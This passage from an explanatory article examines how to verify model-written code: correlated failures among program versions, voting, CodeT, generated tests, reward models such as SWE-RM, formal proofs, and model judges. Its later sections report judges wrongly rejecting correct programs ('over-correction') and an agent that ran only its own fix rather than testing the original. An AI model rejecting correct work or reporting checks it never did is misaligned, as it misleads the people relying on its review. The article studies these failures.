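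Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make them fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Later evidence favoured Knight and Leveson. A NASA-led team that included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 versions of another program and again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

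Voting still helped a great deal. According to the reply, an average version in the original experiment failed about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three failed about 40 times, a seventeenfold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about forty.

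### Independence among model-written programs

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which has revived the question of whether separately written versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at every combination. They chose problems of moderate difficulty, dropped six that allowed several valid outputs, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

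If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and their failures are unrelated, they should have F₁ × F₂ / T failures in common on average. With ten tests, a program that fails three and one that fails four should have 1.2 failures in common. If they have three in common, the overlap is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder than others, which the formula ignores, but the reason programs fail together makes no difference to voting.

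The researchers then simulated majority votes and measured reliability, meaning how often a program or voting group passes every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 for an average single program to 0.90 with three programs voting and 0.91 with five. The five-program vote achieved 44% of the gain expected if programs failed independently, which implies that reliability would then have reached about 0.95.

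Using different models helped most. Five programs by the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain, while five in the same language achieved 37%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. No combination beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS, whose programs had a reliability of 0.98 on their own, compared with 0.97 for the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini.

Writing programs in different languages can prevent some shared mistakes. In Java, a programmer who used the standard rounding function would satisfy the rule that halves go up, because `Math.round` rounds 2.5 to 3. Nogueira and colleagues found that Python programs had the most similar failures, and suggest that this is because those programs rely more on ready-made library functions. But many mistakes, such as choosing a method that is too slow, carry over from one language to another.

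The simulated vote differs from the grouping procedure in two ways. It counts only whether each program passes a test, so three programs that fail in different ways outvote two correct ones. Comparing outputs would instead make the two correct programs the largest group. The vote also treats each test separately. If three programs each fail a different test, the majority vote is correct on every test, but anyone who has to pick one program gets a wrong one. The 0.91 therefore does not estimate how well grouping would work. How often the programs failed together is the more transferable result.

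Reading about 650 of the partly correct programs showed still more overlap. In one problem about regions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Wrong outputs can therefore differ even when all the programs are based on the same misunderstanding. This helps voting because the wrong programs don't agree on an output, but varied outputs don't prove that the reasoning behind the programs was different.

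Among the 12 models, stronger ones had more distinctive failures, whereas in the multiple-choice study described earlier, more accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer. The two studies measured different things, and none of the 12 models was among the largest available, so it is hard to say what to expect from the best current models.

Even recent models tend to pick the same approach to a problem. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 50 solutions per problem from each of 24 models and estimated how many distinct algorithms they contained. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.8. Human solutions to the same problems scored 14.3, even though there were typically only about half as many of them. The models tended to use whichever approach was more popular among humans, so pooling all 24 added less variety than prompting a single model to vary its solutions.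 Programs that use the same algorithm are more likely to share a bug, though they don't always.

### Four models on HumanEval+

One experiment in Liu's study of model consensus closely follows the grouping procedure. Four models each wrote a program for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, and Liu ran the programs on about 25 shared inputs per problem. For each problem, Liu then ran a program from the largest group on held-out tests, which had played no part in the grouping.

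| Behaviour of the four programs | Problems | Chosen program passed | Chosen program failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 147 | 140 (95.2%) | 7 |
| Split | 17 | 9 (52.9%) | 8 |
| **Total** | 164 | 149 (90.9%) | 15 |

Disagreement among the four programs is a useful warning. Checking only the 17 problems where they disagreed, about a tenth of the total, would find eight of the 15 failures. It would miss the other seven, because all four programs agreed on those problems.

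Unanimity is weaker evidence of correctness than a 95.2% pass rate would normally be, because most of the programs were correct anyway. Passes outnumbered failures by about ten to one over all the problems and by 20 to one over the unanimous ones, so unanimous agreement only about doubled the odds that a program was correct.

Choosing by agreement also did slightly worse than the best of the four models, which solved 93.3% of the problems, four problems more than the consensus. But someone who didn't know which model was best could have picked the weakest, which solved only 81.1%.

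The weakest model passed 133 problems, but the chosen program passed 140 of the unanimous ones. So on at least seven of those, the weakest model's program failed held-out tests that the chosen program passed. Unless the grouping left out programs that would not run, the two programs had behaved identically on the 25 shared inputs, so agreement on those inputs did not guarantee agreement on the held-out tests.

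Liu examined six graduate-level science questions, out of 198, on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the grader had not recognised their format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption, similar to the habit of using `round` for halves. For example, they reported an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

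In Liu's formula, the chance that all the models agree on a wrong answer is the chance that they are all wrong multiplied by sᴹ, where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. When four models are all wrong, they agree in only one case in 16 if s = 0.5, but in about two-thirds of cases if s = 0.9. Adding models therefore does little to expose an error that nearly every mistaken model makes.

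### The popularity trap

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports a much worse result for consensus. Ten models each wrote ten candidate programs per problem, and the researchers compared ways of choosing ten of the 100. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the chosen ten passed the tests. The problems included 525 real bugs from Java projects, and for 205 of them at least one of the 100 candidates passed. Choosing the ten candidates most similar to the rest solved only 25, while choosing ten that differed as much as possible solved 164. The researchers call the first method's failure a "popularity trap", in which models keep producing similar but incorrect code.

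However, the study did not measure agreement in the sense used here. One of its measures compares the text and structure of programs, and another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model computes to represent each program. Neither involves running the code. By these measures, two correct programs written in different styles look dissimilar, while `round(mean)` and `math.floor(mean + 0.5)` look similar even though they give different outputs for [2, 3].

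The comparison also favored the diverse selection. Each model's ten candidates were the most likely ones found by a search, and such candidates are often nearly identical. Picking the ten most similar programs is therefore probably like making one guess ten times, while the diverse selection gives up to ten different guesses. The diverse selection solved 160 contest problems, slightly fewer than the 169 solved by taking each model's first candidate.

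Diversity is useful here because tests can sort the ten candidates afterwards. Without tests, a developer would have ten different programs and no way to tell which was right. Grouping by outputs is meant for that situation, but this study doesn't show how well it would have done. The models were also small, with about 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that led many programs to the same wrong answers.

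### When agreement is informative

Agreement is most informative when a task has many possible wrong answers. Two programs with unrelated bugs will rarely return the same long list or large number, but on a yes-or-no task they always match when both are wrong about the same input. Agreement among twenty programs on one yes-or-no answer is therefore weak evidence, although agreement over hundreds of varied inputs is stronger.

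The kind of mistake the models are likely to make also matters. A slip in a loop can differ from program to program. A specification rule that departs from the usual convention is more dangerous, because models that overlook it will probably all follow the convention instead. Cases that programmers commonly forget, like the 180-degree angle, carry the same risk. More samples from one model will repeat such a mistake, and other models will often make it too.

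One can check for this by looking in the specification for rules that differ from the default and adding inputs to which they apply. In the rounding example, that means adding [2, 3] and comparing the outputs with the specification's sentence about halves. Fifteen of the 20 programs return 2, and the other five return 3, which is correct under the specification. If all 20 had used `round`, they would have agreed on that input, but the same comparison would have shown that all of them were wrong.

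## Tests and specifications written by models

Checking outputs against the specification's sentence about halves requires reading that sentence correctly. A model often does this checking by writing tests. The computer then runs the program exactly, but the expected result in each test is only the model's interpretation of the specification. A model that misses the rule about halves will write a test that expects 2 for [2, 3].

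### What the model supplies

A model may supply a test's input, its expected output or even the specification behind them.

| The model supplies | Source of the rest | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | A reference solution computes the expected outputs | The suite omits an input on which a program fails (false acceptance), or includes one that the specification excludes (false rejection) |
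| Inputs and expected outputs | A written specification | In addition, a wrong expected output rejects correct programs and accepts programs with the same mistake |
| The specification as well | A client's request | Programs and tests agree with each other, but both do something the client did not ask for |

A suite whose expected outputs come from a reference solution inherits that solution's quirks, as many human-written suites do. A few failures can be detected without an expected output. If a program crashes on a valid list of integers suggested by a model, the program is faulty whatever output the model expected.

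### CodeT

CodeT, the method that Chen and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to get something useful out of tests that might be wrong. On HumanEval it works as follows:

1. A model writes 100 programs for a task.
2. The same model sees the task again with an empty function body, and writes up to 500 tests.
3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
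5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

For example, if two programs pass the same three tests, their group scores 6. A single program that passes four tests scores only 4, because no other program passes the same four.

The 20 programs from the rounding example show how this can go wrong. The specification requires halves to round up. Eleven of the programs use `round`, and five others are correct. Suppose the model writes ten tests. Four use lists such as [3, 4], for which `round` and the correct method give the same result, and their expected results are right. The other six use lists such as [2, 3], for which the results differ.

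| Tests on halves with the right expected result | Score of the 11 `round` programs | Score of the 5 correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 11 × 4 = 44 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| 5 of 6 | 11 × 5 = 55 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| None | 11 × 10 = 110 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

The remaining four programs drop the fraction, so they fail the first four tests and never win. One wrong expected result is enough to make the wrong group win. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs instead of the number itself, because they thought that passing more tests should count for more than belonging to a larger group. With five of the six expected results right, the correct group then wins by 20.1 to 16.6. With four right, it loses again.

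CodeT's scores are out of date, since the models date from 2022 or earlier, but the comparisons between methods are still useful. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 65.8% when CodeT chose from 100 attempts. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, without the model's predictions of the correct outputs, gave 55.1%, so those predictions did add information.

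Model-written tests helped less when the model was weaker. For code-cushman-001, choosing the group of programs that passed the most tests, regardless of the group's size, solved 29.9% of the problems, fewer than the 33.5% it solved with a single attempt. Tests from a stronger model helped weaker ones. When CodeT used tests by code-davinci-002 to choose among programs written by CodeGen, an open model, it solved 47.7% of the problems, up from 36.7% with CodeGen's own tests.

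Chen and colleagues also report a case in which the top group shared a misreading. HumanEval's `sort_array` task asks for a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The correct sum is the first value plus the last, but some programs added up every value in the list. For [2, 1, 4], the correct sum is 6, so the answer is [4, 2, 1]. Those programs get 7 and return [1, 2, 4].

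Four programs with the same misreading passed 138 tests, and three correct programs passed 158. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives the incorrect group a higher score, 552 to 474. Using the square root of the number of programs narrows the gap, but the incorrect group still wins, 276 to 274.

For 53 of the 164 problems, code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. About a fifth of these failures came from issues such as ambiguous descriptions and missing corner cases. In the rest, the model had failed to understand the task. A model that misunderstands a task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in both its programs and its tests, so in such cases the two are not independent.

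### Blind spots in generated tests

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* measured how many incorrect programs model-written tests miss. Its benchmark has 1,840 problems from programming competitions, with about 37 incorrect human submissions for each. When models wrote 50 complete tests per problem, only a small share were valid against the reference solution. The resulting suites often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they caught every incorrect submission for fewer than 10% of the problems.

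*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* also compared several ways of making tests, using 270 recent problems. The results below are for 50 tests per problem, all written with the help of DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Incorrect programs caught | Problems on which it caught them all |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain: the model writes inputs and expected outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| The model generates random inputs, and a reference solution computes the outputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
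| SAGA: as above, but the model first studies human solutions and mistakes | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Taking the expected outputs from a reference solution helped, though the first two methods differ in other ways too. SAGA, the researchers' own method, shows that outside information also helps in choosing inputs. It gives the model ten correct human solutions per problem, and pairs of failed submissions and their corrections, then asks for inputs that would tell such programs apart.

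Writing more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because tests from one generator tend to catch the same bugs. The study adapts the formula for the effective number of votes on a panel. If a test catches a given bug with probability p, and the average correlation between tests is ρ, the chance that an unlimited number of tests catches the bug levels off at roughly

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This limit is approximate, but detection rates in the experiments did level off below 100%. A generator that never produces a list like [2, 3] will not find the rounding bug, however many attempts it makes.

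The study calls the larger problem a "homogenization trap", in which tests written by models target the mistakes that models make. The errors in model-written programs formed tight clusters, while human errors were spread out, and test suites built from model-written material missed many human bugs. This finding is more relevant to checking human code than to checking a model's code. The table's percentages don't directly measure how well the tests catch errors in a model's code either, because the incorrect submissions are human.

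The study also found that, on problems from the competition site AtCoder, models' solutions did much better on tests written by the same model than on the official tests. One would expect this if a model's tests omit the same cases that its code fails to handle.

The weakness also affects training data when developers use generated tests to select it. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) describes a "verification ceiling", meaning that the quality and variety of the data can't exceed what the model-written checks can verify.

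### Scoring patches without running them

If generated tests only reflect a model's beliefs, one could skip them and train a model to score patches directly. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-RM* for tasks like those in SWE-bench. Their model, also called SWE-RM, runs no code itself. It reads the full record of an agent's work on a task and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

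Two versions of Qwen3-Coder, Flash and Max, attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, and the paper compared ways of choosing one attempt. Agentless and DeepSWE are earlier systems that write tests to reproduce the reported bug and rank attempts by their results on those tests. DeepSWE also has its own scoring model.

| How the attempt was chosen | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 51.6% | 67.0% |
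| Agentless, generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, scoring model | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Generated tests barely improved on a single attempt, and the Agentless tests worsened the stronger model's results. SWE-RM gained 7 to 10 percentage points without running any code. But DeepSWE's scoring model did slightly worse than its tests, so reading code is not inherently a better way to judge it than running it.

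SWE-RM's advantage probably comes largely from its training. Shum and colleagues trained it on records of agents' work, which they had labelled by running the tests supplied with each training task. Models trained on only 500 of these records were poor at choosing between patches, and performance improved as the number rose to about 25,000. SWE-RM therefore relies on many test results, even though it runs no tests when it scores a patch. It may also have learned those tests' consistent errors. The percentages in the table come from SWE-bench's own tests, which are also imperfect.

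A generated test can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one if both pass. SWE-RM can, but its scores are unreliable for individual patches. Given a random passing attempt and a random failing attempt by Max, it scores the passing one higher about 77% of the time. With 32 attempts to choose from, one undeserved high score is enough to select a wrong patch. When SWE-RM gives a patch a low score, it also doesn't provide a failing input that someone could check.

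Combining test results with SWE-RM's scores worked best in training. Shum and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding its attempts based on test results, SWE-RM's scores or both. The model reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified with test results alone and 54.8% with both signals. With SWE-RM alone, it improved quickly at first but levelled off at a lower level. Shum and colleagues attributed this to inaccurate scores that no test had corrected.

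### Proofs of the wrong thing

Unlike tests, which sample inputs, a machine-checked proof applies to every input the specification covers. A developer or a model writes the specification in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. The checker does not check whether the specification describes the intended behavior.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used three proof tools to build formal specifications with proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 solve the tasks with different kinds of help.

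| What the model had | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A proof tool, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A proof tool and the benchmark's formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| The benchmark's specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The model did much better when it was given a good specification, but proving its own specification did not help. The English version raised the pass rate at least as much as the formal ones, so most of the benefit must have come from the specification's content.

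Much of that content came from the developers, because the agents that wrote the benchmark's specifications saw the developers' patch and the hidden tests and adjusted the specifications to match. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue proposed capping a threshold at 1, but the developers set it to infinity, and the hidden test checks for that value. Nobody could infer this from the issue, so the specification had to include it. Part of the gain from 85% to 95% therefore comes from supplying requirements that the task description left out.

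Ma and colleagues nonetheless argue that only a formal specification can close the gap that tests leave. When they added a stricter check, the English version's pass rate fell to 80.0%, while the formal versions stayed between 93.6% and 95.0%. But the check differed between the English and formal versions. In the English condition, a model searched for any input on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' patch, while in the formal conditions the program had to satisfy a specification that leaves some behaviour unspecified.

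The same search reduced the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2% for patches written from the issue alone. Almost a third of the passing patches therefore failed, close to the share that PatchDiff flagged. As with PatchDiff, a patch that differs from the developers' patch is not necessarily wrong.

When the model wrote its own specifications, proving them gave almost no evidence that a patch was correct, because almost every attempt ended in a proof. In one run, the model produced a verified proof for 498 of the 500 tasks, and 429 of the accompanying patches (86.1%) passed the hidden tests.

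One of the 69 failures concerned a Django form in which users pick a date. According to the issue, entering the year 1234567821345678 crashed the server with an overflow error. Django already had code that returns the user's numbers as text for impossible dates such as 30 February. Claude extended that code to overflows, which stopped the crash but made the function return `1234567821345678-1-1`. The developers had made the function return `0-0-0` for overflows, which the form rejects as invalid. The hidden tests check both the returned value and the rejection.

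Claude's specification allowed only two results, a valid date or a fallback. Both patches return a fallback when the year is too large, so the proof would have succeeded for either one.

In a separate experiment on the same task, Claude had to write only a specification, along with a small program that satisfied it. Three model judges assessed the specification on five properties:

- **Sound axioms:** its assumptions about unchanged code are true.
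- **Admissibility:** it covers every input that the corrected code should handle.
- **Soundness:** the intended behaviour satisfies it.
- **Completeness:** no buggy version of the functions it describes can satisfy it.
- **Faithfulness:** it covers all the behaviour that the issue requires.

All three judges accepted the first four properties, with good support from mechanical checks, and rejected faithfulness. They ran the proof tool on a correct program, which passed, and on one with the original bug, which failed. They also compared the assumptions with Python's real date function. But the specification again treated every fallback as the same result and did not describe the returned text, so a program that returned the wrong text for an oversized year would satisfy it.

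No proof tool could have found this omission, because a specification that leaves something out is still consistent. The judges found it, but they could see the developers' fix and the names of the hidden tests. The issue, as Ma and colleagues excerpt it, does not mention `0-0-0`. A judge with only the issue could have objected that the returned text was missing, but could hardly have known what it should be. By the definition of correctness used here, the exact string is a hidden requirement, much like the function name `get_annotation`. The test that the form should reject the date is easier to defend, since few users would want a form to accept that year.

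Across all tasks and proof tools, 56% of Claude's specifications passed the audit. The most common failure was faithfulness, at 42.5%, followed by soundness, at 13.1%. Unlike the proofs, the audit predicted whether a patch would work. When the judges assessed specifications that Claude had written alongside a patch, they rejected 92% of those whose patch failed the hidden tests and 51% of those whose patch passed. If 85% of all patches pass, then about 97% of those with an approved specification do. An approved specification is therefore useful evidence that a patch works, but this result depends partly on the judges' access to the developers' fix.

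### The source of the expected result

The source of an expected result matters more than whether anybody ran the code. In one of Zietsman's planted bugs, a function estimated interest rates between two known points with a straight line, although bond markets conventionally interpolate on a logarithmic scale. Claude reviewed the code five times without a specification and called it correct each time, but a test written in advance caught the bug.

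The test caught the error because it contained a fact about bond markets that the reviewer lacked, not because it ran the code. If Claude had written the test with only the reviewer's knowledge, it would presumably have calculated the expected rate with a straight line, and the function would have passed.

Running a model-written test shows what the program actually outputs, which rules out misreadings of the code, but it doesn't show what the program should output. When the test fails, the next step is to check why the model expected a different result. If that result follows from a sentence in the specification or a calculation anyone can redo, it doesn't matter that a model wrote the test. If the model can't give such a reason, the failure shows only that the program and the model disagree.

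## When tests and models disagree

Tests may fail a program that model judges approve, or pass one that the judges reject. Which check to believe depends on how often each one passes incorrect code, how often it rejects correct code, and how often the program's author writes correct code.

### Working out the odds

Suppose 60% of an author's programs are correct. The tests reject 10% of the correct programs and accept 5% of the incorrect ones. A panel of model judges rejects 5% of the correct programs and accepts 20% of the incorrect ones. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so a mistake by the tests on a program doesn't change the chance that the panel misjudges it.

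Of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct. The tests fail 60 of these, and the panel approves 57 of the 60. The tests also fail 380 of the 400 incorrect programs, and the panel approves 76 of those. So the panel approves 133 programs that fail the tests, and 57 of them (43%) are correct.

| Tests | Panel | Correct programs | Incorrect programs | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
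| Pass | Approves | 513 | 4 | 99% |
| Pass | Rejects | 27 | 16 | 63% |
| Fail | Approves | 57 | 76 | 43% |
| Fail | Rejects | 3 | 304 | 1% |

The tests are right more often than the models in both conflicts, but not by much. Someone who always sided with the tests would be wrong about 73 of the 176 disputed programs.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easier to see which numbers matter. The odds that a program is correct start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each verdict multiplies them by how much more often correct programs get that verdict than incorrect ones do. For a program that fails the tests but has the panel's approval, the odds are

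1.5 × (0.10 / 0.95) × (0.95 / 0.20) = 0.75,

which is a probability of 43%. The failed tests divide the odds by 9.5, and the panel's approval multiplies them by 4.75.

When a program fails the tests but the panel approves it, the odds that it is correct triple if the tests reject 30% of correct programs instead of 10%, and the probability becomes 69%. With these figures, such a program is more likely to be correct than not once the tests reject more than about 13% of correct programs. A better author also raises the probability, to 67% if 80% of the programs are correct and the tests keep their original error rates.

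When a program passes the tests but the panel rejects it, the chance that it is correct depends most on the tests' false acceptance rate and the panel's false rejection rate. If the tests accept 20% of incorrect programs instead of 5%, that chance falls from 63% to 30%. If the panel rejects 20% of correct programs instead of 5%, it rises from 63% to 87%.

### When the errors are related

The tests and the panel may also misjudge the same programs, for instance if the model that wrote the tests misread the specification the same way the judges did. In the example, the panel rejects 30 correct programs. Suppose 15 of these also fail the tests, instead of 3, and the panel approves 10 of the 20 incorrect programs that pass the tests, instead of 4.

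When the two checks conflict, the probabilities are then much the same as before, at 39% and 60%. But errors become more common when the checks agree. The share of incorrect programs among those both approve rises from 0.8% to 1.9%, and the share of correct programs among those both reject rises from 1% to nearly 5%. These errors are also the hardest to notice, because there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to review the program.

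A panel that shares the author's mistakes has a larger effect on cases where the panel and the tests disagree. If the panel accepts 50% of this author's incorrect programs instead of 20%, a program that fails the tests but that the panel approves is correct only 23% of the time.

The panel's error rates also have to be measured for the panel as a whole. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, and a program that fails the tests but gets the majority's approval would be correct 72% of the time. If the five judges give identical verdicts on half of the programs, as in one of the hypothetical panels described earlier, the 72% drops to 52%.

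In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three models judged 8,743 patches that 35 coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. On the same tasks, the judges approved failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. Shared mistakes could explain this, since a strong agent's wrong patches may look more convincing. Unfair tests could also explain it, because a strong agent's failed patches are more likely to be correct, as the calculation with the better author shows, and the judges would then often be right to approve them.

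To estimate how many of the test results were wrong, Li drew a sample of 489 patches, including many where the tests had disagreed with most of the judges. Another model, GPT-5.5, examined each patch without knowing the test result or the judges' verdicts, but it did see the developers' patch and tests, which could have biased its judgment. Li says that GPT-5.5 can err and that independent human review is still pending.

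A faulty test also tends to affect every correct program on its task. A false rejection rate of 10% could mean that every task's tests reject one correct program in ten, or that the tests for one task in ten reject every correct program and the rest reject none. Hidden names such as `get_annotation` produce something closer to the second pattern. Under that pattern, if one program fails the tests but the panel approves it, there is about an even chance (49%) that the task's tests are faulty. If the same happens to a second program, written and judged independently of the first, the chance rises to 89%.

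*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, recommends investigating the benchmark when several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the expected result. The researchers found 28 defects in their own grading code, 24 of which caused false rejections. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Separately written programs can share a misreading, though, so their agreement justifies inspecting the tests but not overruling them.

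### Rejections of supposedly correct code

If model judges often reject correct code, their objections to a program that passes its tests deserve less weight. Published estimates of how often they do this vary widely.

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models whether the reference solutions from HumanEval and two other collections of short Python programs, MBPP and QuixBugs, met their task descriptions. GPT-4o approved 52% of the HumanEval solutions when it gave only a verdict, 22% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 11% when it also had to fix any fault it reported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's approvals fell from 78% to 67% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59% to 53%.

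Jin and Chen call this over-correction. A model asked to repair a program tends to judge it faulty. The effect was not uniform, since Claude approved 66% of the MBPP solutions when it had to explain its verdict and 57% when it did not. Two prompts that dropped the request for a fix often helped. One had the model summarise what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two, which raised GPT-4o's approval rate on HumanEval to 85%.

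These scores cover only programs that the benchmarks label correct. A model that approved everything would score 100%, so the results don't show whether the gentler prompts let more bugs through. Every rejection also counts as a mistake, even if the reference solution is wrong.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, replicated a later, larger version of Jin and Chen's study. In that version, five models rejected an average of 42% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 61% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag used the same programs and prompts, added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, and tested six models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Farrag checked the answer key before scoring the judges.

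The tests released with the MBPP programs turned out to check nothing. For the rounding task from earlier, a test of the same form would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 4]) == 4
```

These lines define a function called `check`, but the comparison runs only if another line calls `check` on a program. The released code had no such line, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 reference programs and 252 of the deliberately buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 reference programs and none of the buggy ones passed.

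The 533 reference programs also included only 91 distinct programs. Eight of the 91 failed stronger tests, and with their copies they accounted for 46 of the 533. A judge that correctly rejected one of these eight could therefore lose credit for every copy.

Farrag removed the programs whose labels conflicted with the strongest public tests. On the 424 remaining programs labeled correct, the six judges' false rejection rate was 10.6% when they were asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when they were also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then examined each of the 135 programs that at least one judge had rejected under the longer prompt.

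| Result of the examination | Programs |
|---|---|
| Defect already known from earlier checks | 38 |
| Newly found defect | 39 |
| Description too ambiguous to decide | 29 |
| No defect found | 23 |
| Earlier classification unchanged | 6 |

At least 77 of the 135 programs (57%) were defective, although all of them had passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues had also found a few defective programs that passed the tests among their judges' apparent mistakes, but here such cases were the majority. With the corrected labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% for a bare verdict and 5.9% for the longer prompt.

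In 29 of the 39 newly found cases, at least one judge that rejected the program named the actual defect. In the other ten, the judges that rejected the program were right, but none identified the defect.

Many of the new defects are minor. Of the 39 defective programs, 28 are Java translations and 22 fail only at a numeric limit. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, so adding 2,000,000,000 to itself gives −294,967,296. That output is wrong if the description asks for the sum of any integers, but a maintainer who never expects such large numbers might not care. The false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit are counted as correct.

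Farrag also searched hardest among the programs that the judges had rejected, so defective programs that every judge approved could easily have gone unnoticed. These would make the corrected false rejection rates slightly too low, and they would also be uncounted false acceptances. On the other hand, the ambiguous programs still count as correct, and a judge that rejected one may have had a defensible reading of the description.

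The number of objections gave some indication of whether a program was defective. By Farrag's counts, defective programs averaged 3.7 rejections with a usable fix, out of a possible six, while the other disputed programs averaged 2.1. The search may have produced part of that difference, because Farrag had more suggested inputs to try when a program had more objectors.

Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between judges. Under the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, which made Opus seem much more reliable. But across all six judges, about 70% of the rejections that came with a usable fix were of programs that really were defective. Some of Haiku's extra rejections were therefore probably right, and Opus may have missed some of the same defects.

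### From an objection to a failing input

Some objections are easy to check. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a buggy program from QuixBugs that was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself repeatedly:

```python
return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. Haiku pointed out that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which calls `gcd(14, 21)` again, without end. Anyone can run the program on 35 and 21 and see that it never returns. The right answer, 7, follows from the definition of a greatest common divisor, so nobody has to trust Haiku's general judgement. Haiku's fix made the remainder the second argument, and the program then returned 7.

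Many objections don't include an input, but a proposed fix can help find one. A computer can run the original program and the fix on many inputs and compare the outputs. Jin and Chen's later study used a filter like this to reverse doubtful rejections, and Farrag applied it to 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct.

In 39 of the 195 cases, the program and the fix gave the same output on every generated input, so there was no sign that the supposed fault affected the program's behaviour. In another 82 cases, involving 28 programs, they gave different outputs on at least one input. Farrag checked those inputs against the task descriptions. The description allowed the input in 64 cases, and of these it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's output in only two.

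A proposed fix that behaves differently from the original program may still be wrong. Among the fixes that judges proposed for programs still considered correct after Farrag's examination, 29% failed the tests or would not run. The comparison is useful because it produces an input on which the two programs differ, which someone can then check against the specification.

A judge that is allowed to run code won't necessarily use it to test its objections to a program. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 HumanEval programs and allowed it to run Python. It rejected all 157 buggy programs, but also 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). In 168 of the 171 sessions in which it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that it works, but not that the original was broken.

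Giving judges test results is no substitute either. When Farrag showed them what each program returned on the examples in its task description, false rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points on the uncorrected labels, but there was no clear change on the corrected ones. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six judges saw the official test results for a coding agent's patches. According to Farrag's summary, five of them then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as acceptable, so a judge could get a perfect score by repeating the test results, which would add no evidence beyond the tests themselves.

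### Auditing SWE-Bench Pro

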